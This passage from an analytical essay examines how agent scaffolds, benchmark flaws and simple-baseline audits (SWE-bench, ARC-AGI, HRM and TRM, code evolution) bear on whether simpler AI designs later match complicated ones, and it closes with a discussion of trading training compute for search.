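Much of the interface made up for the model's weaknesses. In about half of the runs on the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that failed the syntax check. An attempt to edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2 percent.

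### Agentless: a fixed procedure

In SWE-agent, the model decides what to do next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, took that freedom away. They argued that the models of the time got confused when they had to make 30 or 40 open-ended choices, and that one mistake could spoil everything after it. Their program follows the same procedure for every bug:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and picks the most suspicious ones. A separate search adds files whose text resembles the bug report.
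2. The model reads an outline of those files and narrows the location down to particular functions or lines. It does the last part of this four times.
3. For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes 10 possible repairs, or 40 in all.
4. The model writes 40 tests that try to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the original code and keeps the most common test that succeeds.
5. The program keeps the repairs that break the fewest existing tests, then drops those that fail the new test, unless all of them do. It submits the most common repair that remains.

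With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0 percent of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3 percent at $2.53 per problem. Switching SWE-agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score only to 23.0 percent, so the choice of scaffold mattered more here than the choice between these two models.

Agentless is easier to follow than SWE-agent, but its designers made more of the decisions. It also chose from 40 repairs, while SWE-agent produced only one, so the extra attempts may explain much of the difference in results. The selection was far from perfect, since only 94 of the 213 tests that reproduced a bug gave the right result after Xia and colleagues applied the official repair. MentatBot, a commercial system, solved 38.0 percent with GPT-4o, so Agentless was the best open system of its time but not the best overall.

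### mini-SWE-agent: a loop and a command line

The SWE-agent team later asked whether an agent could be 100 times simpler and still work "nearly as well", according to the mini-swe-agent project page. Their new scaffold, mini-swe-agent, sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model returns, adds the output to the conversation, and repeats until the model submits its work. This loop takes about 100 lines of Python, plus roughly another 100 of supporting code. The scaffold has no special commands for searching, viewing or editing, and no fixed order of steps.

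In July 2025, the team announced that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked. It later reached 74 percent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These scores aren't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 18 percent, because both the model and the problems changed. But GPT-4 Turbo did badly with only a command line, while newer models solve most of the problems that way. With newer models, mini-SWE-agent very probably matches the capability of the 2024 SWE-agent.

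It is harder to establish that a simple agent matches the best reported results. By February 2026, the highest reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent, possibly with a different model from the simple agent's. The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models under equal conditions and deliberately doesn't tune it for higher scores. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI reports that models did significantly better after it made a major upgrade to its own scaffold and released a new version of its test. Because Epoch made both changes together, the scaffold's effect can't be separated from the test's, but the improvement is some evidence that scaffolds still matter for coding.

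### Flawed tests and remembered answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the hidden tests required details that the bug report didn't specify. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report.

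The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full set, so a model that relied only on the bug reports might struggle to score much above 84 percent.

Models may also have memorized the answers. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of the Django username bug, it wrote out the problem and the exact fix.

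This weakens the evidence for simple scaffolds. A model that already knows the repair hardly needs good search commands, so a bare command line may look more adequate than it would on an unfamiliar program. The 2024 comparisons are less affected because they tested the same model with two scaffolds, and it could use whatever it remembered with either one.

OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found much less evidence of memorized answers. It later reported that the best models' scores on the test's public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain all the recent progress in coding, but these scores don't show how much of the progress came from the models and how much from their scaffolds.

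### Land's search on ARC-AGI-2

Memorized answers are less of a concern with the ARC-AGI puzzles, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for official scores. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, shapes look like spaceships with colored specks inside, and the rule moves the specks from the exhaust end to the nose.

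The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Solvers get two guesses at each answer. The best early programs searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Some researchers have trained small networks specifically for the puzzles. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, leaves out puzzles that were too easy to solve by brute-force search.

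*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that led the official ranking on February 3, 2026. It asks three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, for up to 29 solutions to each puzzle. Eight come from reading the grids as text, 10 from looking at pictures of them, and 11 from writing a program that applies the rule. If the early solutions agree, the system skips the rest.

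Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the solutions. Each reads all of them, with their reasoning, and picks a first choice, which gets two points, and a second choice, which gets one. For example, if the judges pick A then B, A then C, and B then A, solution A gets five points, B three and C one, so the system submits A and B.

Land's system scored 72.9 percent at $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 percent at $1.90. The scaffold added 20 points for about 20 times the cost, though part of the gain came from the other two models. Land suspects that failed requests to OpenAI's servers inflated the cost, since his own run on the public puzzles cost about half as much.

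The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles. Judging from Land's figures, a simple vote among the same solutions would have solved 120. The judges added seven by picking correct answers that most of the solutions had missed, and one by combining parts of several wrong answers. Most of the gain over a single model therefore probably came from the number and variety of attempts. Land also found that simpler instructions worked better, because telling the models how to reason, or having them revise their answers repeatedly, made the solutions too similar.

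Land expected the gap between his system and the best single model to narrow as models improved. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's system for difficult problems, reached 84.6 percent later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5 percent in July. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra later passed Google's AI co-mathematician.

Land's system lost its lead to Deep Think within weeks, but Deep Think isn't necessarily simpler. It may itself run an elaborate procedure, such as writing several solutions and comparing them. An earlier preview cost $77.16 per puzzle, about twice as much as Land's system, which suggests that it did a lot of computation for each answer. If Deep Think does run such a procedure, Google has moved the search into its own product, where outsiders can't see how complicated it is.

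### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. The score compares the player's number of actions with the number that people needed, so wasted actions lower it.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold, or harness, kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts.

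OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep Sol's reasoning from move to move and the other, called compaction, to summarize a long record instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when it came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on its unpublished games for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

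| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Total cost | Harness with OpenAI's context management | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

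The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's setup than with maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI's setup was also cheaper at every effort level.

TNW admits that it earlier compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. Changing the harness added the remaining 37 points to Astra's score.

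ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The other harness shows what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

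Astra's result shows that a simple harness can limit a strong model's performance if it discards something the model relies on. It doesn't show that a strong model needs many hand-designed parts, because the better harness contains no rules or strategies for the games and isn't clearly more complicated than the standard one.

### When better models need less software

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends removing parts of a scaffold as models improve, because each part rests on an assumption about what the model can't do. SWE-agent's syntax check rested on the assumption that the model would often make invalid edits, and Agentless's fixed procedure on the assumption that it would choose its next steps badly. These parts lose their value when the assumptions stop being true. The olympiad results fit this pattern, since the AutoFyn scaffold helped GLM 5.2 much more than it helped the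 stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

A better model can also make one part of a scaffold unnecessary while others stay useful. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a scaffold in which separate agents plan, write and evaluate an application. Anthropic developed this design after further changes to an earlier scaffold stopped helping. The blogger timetobuildbob writes in *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* that Anthropic's engineers stopped dividing the work into short stages once they had Claude Opus 4.6, which could stay on track without the stages.

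A model with better reasoning still needs memory and a way to run programs. It can't use reasoning that the scaffold has deleted, and it can't test a repair without running the code. A stronger model may even gain more from having both. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the record added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's, though the two models played different sets of games. Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by about 60 percent, so which model gained more depends on the measure.

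Strong models can also write parts of the scaffold. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. SWE-agent's designers had to work out which tools a model would need, whereas Astra built its own for each game as it played.

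## Re-testing published designs against simple baselines

AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1 became famous partly because such simple methods did so well, so a list of famous cases can't show how often simple methods do well. Audits are less selective. In an audit, researchers compare other people's published designs, often a whole group, with simple baselines under equal conditions.

### How a comparison becomes unfair

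A paper that introduces a new design normally reports that the design beats a baseline. The authors have usually tuned the new design at length, while the baseline runs on default settings or its score comes from an older paper. The reported gap then includes the benefit of that tuning. DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO could easily have had this problem. If the team had tried PPO only at the usual value of λ, it would have reported a large win for GRPO.

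New designs also tend to arrive with other changes, such as more training data, a longer training run or a better training method, and their authors may credit the part that interests them most. Finding the cause of an improvement requires changing one thing at a time. A puzzle-solving network from 2025 shows how much difference this can make.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network called HRM, which they based on the idea that different areas of the brain work at different speeds. It has two modules, each a four-layer transformer. The slow module is meant for planning and the fast one for detailed calculation. HRM solves a Sudoku like this:

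1. The fast module updates its internal state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
3. The modules repeat both steps, which makes six updates in all.
4. The program reads a complete answer from the slow module's state.
5. A new round starts from the states the modules have reached. There can be up to 16 rounds.

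In training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the network each time.

HRM had only 27 million parameters and trained from scratch on about 1,000 examples per task. It scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC puzzles, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.0 percent for an ordinary transformer of HRM's size. Wang and colleagues credited the brain-inspired design, but HRM both had the two modules and could work in repeated rounds and decide when to stop, while the ordinary transformer had neither feature.

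ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tests how much the two-module design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) contributes to its scores. The foundation first confirmed that HRM worked. It scored 32 percent on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and it matched HRM when both used a single round of refinement. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

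The repeated rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using more rounds in training. A model trained with 16 rounds but limited to one at test time beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points. Repeated rounds were not new to HRM. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes HRM as a set of additions to the Universal Transformer, an older design that runs the same layers repeatedly.

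ARC Prize also examined the training data. HRM trained on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated, reflected or recolored. At test time, it also solved altered copies and submitted the most common answers. The copies were essential, but 300 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000.

When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the test grid and an ID number, not the example pairs. It must have learned the rule for that ID from the examples during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data, though training doesn't include the test answers. HRM learned mostly about the particular puzzles in the test, and much less about puzzles in general. When the foundation trained it on just the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, its score fell only from 41 to 31 percent.

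### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a current answer, y, and a set of working notes, z. For a puzzle x, it makes two kinds of update with the same network f:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

Because x appears only in the first line, its presence or absence signals whether the network should improve the notes or the answer. TRM completes this cycle three times per round and, like HRM, can run for 16 rounds.

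| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | 27 million | 7 million (5 million for Sudoku) |
| Sudoku-Extreme, very hard Sudokus (%) | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard, shortest paths through mazes (%) | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (%) | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (%) | 5.0 | 7.8 |

TRM also dropped a mathematical shortcut from HRM's training. HRM learned from only the last two of its six updates, which is a good approximation if the states have settled enough that further updates would barely change them. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that six updates are too few for the states to settle. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found that HRM violates this assumption and can get stuck on a false solution. TRM instead learns from all seven updates in the last cycle.

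An ablation on Sudoku-Extreme shows which changes mattered:

| Change to TRM | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| HRM's method for deciding when to stop | 86.1 |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4 |
| No averaging of the network's weights during training | 79.9 |
| Four layers instead of two, with half as many updates to the notes | 79.5 |
| Notes split into six parts | 77.6 |
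| Attention layers restored | 74.7 |
| One state instead of separate notes and answer | 71.9 |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5 |

TRM scores 56.5 percent with HRM's shortcut, almost the same as HRM's 55.0. Removing a network and half the layers made TRM smaller and somewhat more accurate, but most of its lead on Sudoku depended on the fuller training method. That method is easier to justify than the shortcut but takes more memory. Averaging the weights, a standard technique that HRM didn't use, added another 7.5 points.

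The comparison between TRM and HRM changes several things at once. It takes HRM's scores from the original HRM paper, which didn't use the best available settings. When Jolicoeur-Martineau increased the number of updates HRM makes per round, its Sudoku score rose to as much as 62.3 percent. TRM still led by 25 points, a gap too large for HRM's settings to explain.

The difference in size is also partly misleading, because the usual figures leave out the numbers that each model learns for its puzzle IDs. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts about 449 million of these in each model. With them included, HRM has 476 million parameters on ARC-AGI-1 and TRM has 456 million, so TRM is only about 4 percent smaller.

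*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a released version of TRM. The model scored 40 percent when its answers were chosen by a vote across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and 29.25 percent with a single attempt. With the wrong puzzle IDs, it scored zero. It reached nearly all of its accuracy in the first step of recursion, scoring 38.25 percent then and 40.5 percent at the end. The parts of HRM that survived were therefore the altered copies, the puzzle IDs and training with repeated refinement.

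Four months after HRM appeared, TRM matched it on all four tests with a simpler network. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that TRM won first place among that year's papers. TRM was still far from matching frontier systems, though. One built on the language model Grok 4 had already scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

### Later tests of the two modules

Other groups have since tested HRM's hierarchy under more equal conditions. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module, using the same number of parameters. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation.

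*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) ran a similar test in language models. Adding a second state and the fast-and-slow schedule raised scores by more than a point on three benchmarks, lowered them by more than a point on three others, and made one mathematics score much worse. Both states shared one module in this test, so separate modules might still help. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a language model with HRM's design outperformed two other designs that reuse their layers. This is the best evidence so far for the original design, though the paper's comparison of separate and shared modules also changed other things.

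Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, went a step further than TRM and merged the notes and the answer into one state, s. Simply merging them fails, because the network memorizes its training puzzles. Their version, STRM, avoids this by changing each number in the state at its own rate, a:

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s + x)

This leaves out a step that rescales s. Suppose a number in the state is 10 and the network's new output for it is 20. If a is 1, the number becomes 20 at once. If a is 1/49, the slowest rate, it moves only to about 10.2. The program reads its answer from the slower half of the numbers.

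STRM reached 92.1 percent on Sudoku-Extreme, and a carefully tuned TRM reached 88.3 percent. When every number had the same rate, the final version of STRM scored about 9 points lower. STRM replaces HRM's two modules with one state and one loop, but it still relies on fast and slow processes working together. That gives some support to the idea behind HRM, at least for Sudoku.

Glass and colleagues also found an error in TRM's maze data. A maze can have several equally short paths, and the test accepts only the one that a tie-breaking rule selects. TRM's training program rotated and reflected each maze together with its path, which often produced a path that broke the rule. With corrected paths, TRM scored 94.5 percent instead of the published 85.3, and STRM scored 94.2. If they had used the published score as their baseline, they would have reported a nine-point improvement that came from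 the corrected paths rather than the new design.

They then retrained three other recursive networks on the 1,000 Sudokus that TRM uses:

| Network | Published score (%) | Score when retrained (%) | What the published score relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM | 94.2 | 71.1 | About 100 times the computation |
| SFPRM | 96.6 | 73.6 | 5,000 training puzzles |
| RSM | 97.5 | 20.5 | 3.8 million training puzzles and extra computation at test time |
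| TRM | 87.4 | 88.3 | 1,000 training puzzles |

All three networks do better than TRM in the published scores but worse when run under TRM's conditions. The second comparison is also biased, because Glass and colleagues tuned TRM thoroughly but ran the other networks with settings their developers had chosen for different conditions.

Recursive networks have also become more complex. Shakhvalieva and colleagues went back to four layers and added components that limit how far each update can move the state. Their model scored 98.4 percent on Sudoku and 59.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, well above TRM. The ARC-AGI-1 scores they list for HRM and TRM are identical to the published ones, so they may not come from new runs, but the lead is large either way.

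### Audits from 2017 to 2021

Researchers had been re-testing published designs against simple baselines for years. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave LSTMs, a type of network introduced in 1997, the same automatic tuning as two newer designs. The LSTMs beat both and set records on two standard text datasets. Transformers overtook LSTMs soon afterward, so the results were accurate for the designs of the day but would have been a poor basis for predicting what came next.

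In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) examined programs that design neural networks automatically. Their baseline picked designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on one language test and one image test. People had already restricted the choice to sensible networks, which probably left little for the search method to improve.

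In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined neural networks that recommend products or films. They took 18 methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple techniques, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat those techniques but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

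In metric learning, networks learn to measure how similar two images are. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many papers had paired a new training method with a stronger network. When every method used the same network and the same tuning, the newer methods were only slightly better than those from more than a decade earlier.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested many published changes to the transformer in one program and found that most made no meaningful difference. Several helped, including a new type of activation function and a simpler way of rescaling the network's internal values, both of which HRM and TRM use. Narang and colleagues didn't tune the settings separately for each change, so they may have missed others that work.

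### Code evolution

In code evolution, a language model writes programs, a computer tests them, and the model then tries to improve or combine some of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical results. Such systems can have thousands of lines of code and elaborate rules for choosing which programs the model sees next.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simpler methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. It doesn't favor the better programs when it makes that selection. The baselines had the same budget as the complicated system in each task:

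| Task | Complicated system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 optimization problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

Sequential sampling did at least as well as the complicated system on 20 of the 29 problems. Independent sampling did so on only 14, and it clearly lost to AIDE in the machine learning competitions, where learning from earlier attempts helps. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, but one of ShinkaEvolve's designers helped with the runs, so the team is unlikely to have set it up badly.

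AlphaEvolve did better. Gideoni and colleagues couldn't run it because Google hasn't released it, so they used its published results, which beat sequential sampling on five of the nine mathematical problems. One of the five is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, all touching it. AlphaEvolve fitted 593 and sequential sampling 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its design may not explain its better results. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later study in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment instead of $20.

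They also found that two things mattered more than the search method. One was the advice in the instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles into a square include hints from experts. All three runs with the hints reached the best result its developers had reported, but only one of three did with a plain description of the problem. Giving the hints to only one system in a comparison would make its search method look better than it is.

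The other was how people set up the problem. For one inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost 20 times as large as the first.

In another experiment, systems designed scaffolds for answering contest mathematics questions. Each system tried dozens of scaffolds and kept the one that scored highest on a small set of questions. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If 50 scaffolds are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. In the experiment, the chosen scaffolds scored over 10 points lower on new questions. They all did worse than a simple vote, which asks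 the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The vote's score fell by only about 5 points. When the researchers re-tested the most promising scaffolds before choosing, independent sampling found one about as good as the vote.

### Why these counts don't give a base rate

Simple methods often beat six of the seven recommender systems, and sequential sampling was competitive on 20 of 29 problems. These fractions don't measure the chance that a simpler method will later match a landmark system like AlphaFold 2.

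Audits can overstate how often simple methods match published designs, mainly because auditors choose literatures they already doubt. Suppose a simple method can match 20 of 100 published designs. Auditors with good instincts might test 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 80. They would find that simple methods match 15 of 25 designs, or 60 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent. Journals and readers may add to the bias, since they find it less interesting when a published method works as described. Excluding designs that auditors can't reproduce biases the result in the other direction, and this removed 11 of the 18 recommender systems before the comparison began.

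Landmark systems also differ from the typical paper in an audit. Most audited papers claimed modest gains over baselines that their own authors had run, and tuning those baselines better can often erase such gains. AlphaFold 2's median error was about a third of the next best method's, in a contest where rival teams entered their own programs and had a strong incentive to tune them.

Audits also differ in testing whether a simple method that already existed would have done as well. For recommender systems, one often would have. In 2016, no simple Go program came close to AlphaGo, so an audit then would have favored the complicated design. The simpler program that later overtook it relied on improvements that researchers had not yet made.

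A finding of "no difference" can also mean that the test was too weak. Neri and colleagues added a third level of recursion to HRM and TRM and saw no consistent benefit, but they trained on a single chip, and every version solved almost none of the puzzles. They rightly left open whether a third level helps.

Stockfish's tests of proposed simplifications come closer to a full record because the project logs failures as well as successes, but its developers presumably propose only removals they think might pass. To measure how often simpler algorithms later match complicated designs, someone would have to list landmark systems when they appear, before anyone knows which will be simplified, and check them all after a fixed number of years.

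## Why complicated designs come first, and where the complexity goes

The eight cases differ in what the later designers removed, what replaced it, how long the change took and how good the result was. AlphaFold 2 has two rows because two later programs simplified it in different ways.

| Earlier and later system | Removed | Replacement | Wait | Learned from earlier systems' outputs | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
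| Deep Blue, Stockfish | Handwritten scoring rules | Neural network | 26 years | Yes | Capability and frontier |
| AlphaZero, chess networks without search | Search during play | Networks trained on the results of searches | 7 years | Yes | Close to capability, not frontier |
| AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero | Human games, handmade features, rollouts | Self-play and a deeper network | 2 years | No | Capability and frontier |
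| AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 | Structure module | Diffusion model | 3 years | Partly | Capability, probably frontier in 2024 |
| AlphaFold 2, SimpleFold | Alignment, pair table, triangle updates | General transformer and a protein language model | 4 years | Yes, mostly | Neither, except on some kinds of protein |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, Gemini Deep Think | Lean, hand translation, geometry engine | General language model | 1 year | Unknown | Capability, level with the best formal system of 2025 |
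| Expected recipe for o1, R1-Zero | Step grader, tree search, value model | Answer checker and group average | 4 months | Slightly | Capability and frontier in mathematics, not in programming |
| SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent | Special commands | Stronger language models | 1 year | Unknown | Very probably capability, frontier unclear |
| HRM, TRM | Second module, half the layers | Fuller training method | 4 months | No | Capability, not frontier |

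The waits run from four months to 26 years because only some of the removed parts were useful. HRM's second module contributed little, so anyone could have left it out from the start. Stockfish's handwritten rules were useful, so the developers couldn't delete them until they had a network that scored positions better and ran fast enough to use inside a search.

### What caused the simplifications

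Deep Blue is the clearest case of designers using knowledge in place of computation. Nobody in 1997 could train a network on hundreds of billions of scored positions, but IBM's team could ask grandmasters what mattered and build their answers into chips. Sutton's essay describes this cause of complicated designs. Hyung Won Chung made a similar argument about the transformer in a 2024 Stanford course, where he gave what he called a "highly-opinionated" account of how each early development became less relevant with more compute.

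A shortage of compute explains less in the other cases. AlphaGo Zero used a lot of computation for self-play, but much of its improvement came from a better network design. A shortage of known protein structures limited AlphaFold 2 more than a shortage of chips did. TRM appeared four months after HRM, too soon for cheaper hardware to matter.

Designers also add parts faster than they can test them. Ten optional parts allow 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own training run. A team trying to win a contest has little reason to remove something that might help, which is probably why AlphaFold 2 kept a component for handling 3D space that turned out to be nearly redundant. HRM's hierarchy and many of the techniques for training small reasoning models also look like parts that nobody had tested thoroughly.

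Testing parts one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because their benefits overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training compute various improvements to language models save. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the improvements together reduced compute only 7.9-fold.

Untested parts don't explain the Go case. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo's rollouts, and they became unnecessary only when it had a better network.

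In several cases, one learned part replaced many hand-designed ones. Stockfish's network replaced hundreds of scoring rules, and AlphaFold 3's diffusion model replaced most of the special machinery in AlphaFold 2's structure module. Training sets all of a network's values together, so nobody has to tune them one by one.

Learning didn't always beat hand-tuning, though. In 1990, the developers of Chinook, a draughts program, tried Deep Thought's method of tuning weights automatically, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, but nothing they tried matched their hand-tuned values. In 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory, an Othello program called Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 on an ordinary PC. Machine learning had tuned every part of how it chose moves. So learned evaluation could work well in at least one game despite the shortage of compute at the time.

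R1-Zero went in the opposite direction, because the step grader and the value model that DeepSeek left out were themselves learned.

Some later systems were simpler because they learned from an earlier system's outputs, a method called distillation. SimpleFold and DeepMind's searchless chess network were both trained this way, and Stockfish's own first network learned from the scores that moderately deep searches had assigned to millions of positions. These designs couldn't have come first in the form they took. Distillation isn't always necessary, though, since neither AlphaGo Zero nor TRM learned from its predecessor's outputs.

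Finally, training methods and hardware improved for reasons that had little to do with any one system. AlphaGo Zero borrowed residual networks from image recognition, and mini-SWE-agent works because language models got better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to separate such causes for nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, a reduction of about 600 times. The essay suggests this breakdown:

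- 6 times from cheaper hardware
- 5 times from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 times from software that uses the hardware better
- 8 times from better training data

These factors multiply to 600, but they are rough guesses by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models. If they are approximately right, changes to the learning algorithm account for only a small part of the saving.

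### Training in exchange for search

The searchless chess networks moved computation from playing to training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones measured the rate at which one can be traded for the other in the game Hex. He trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. He then had snapshots play on a 9-by-9 board, searching between 1 and 512 positions per move.

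For the same playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much run-time compute. As a formula,

run-time compute needed = R × (T′ / T)^(−1.18)

where R is the run-time compute needed at first, T is the original training compute and T′ is the new amount. The exponent is 1.18 because 10^1.18 is about 15.

Suppose a Hex program searches 225 positions per move. With ten times the training compute and a network of the same size, it could play equally well by searching 15. With a hundred times the original compute, it would need to search only one, which is effectively no search, and more training couldn't reduce the search further.

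This saves computation overall only if people use the program enough. Let T now be the original training compute and U the run-time compute that the program would use over its lifetime. Using ten times the training compute changes the total from T + U to 10T + U/15, which is lower only if U is more than about 9.6 times T. A program with millions of users might exceed that threshold, while one built for a single tournament probably wouldn't.

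In the same experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect. A player rated 500 points below an opponent should score only about 5% against them. A designer with a tenth of a rival's compute would therefore need built-in knowledge that added about 500 Elo points to catch up.

Other games may have different rates. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero-style players of Connect Four and Pentago improved with training compute at similar rates, which differed from the rate in Jones's Hex data. The paper suggests the games or the network designs could explain the difference. Jones's exchange rate also comes from a board small enough for his best networks to play perfectly, which no chess or Go program can do.

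### Simpler designs can cost more

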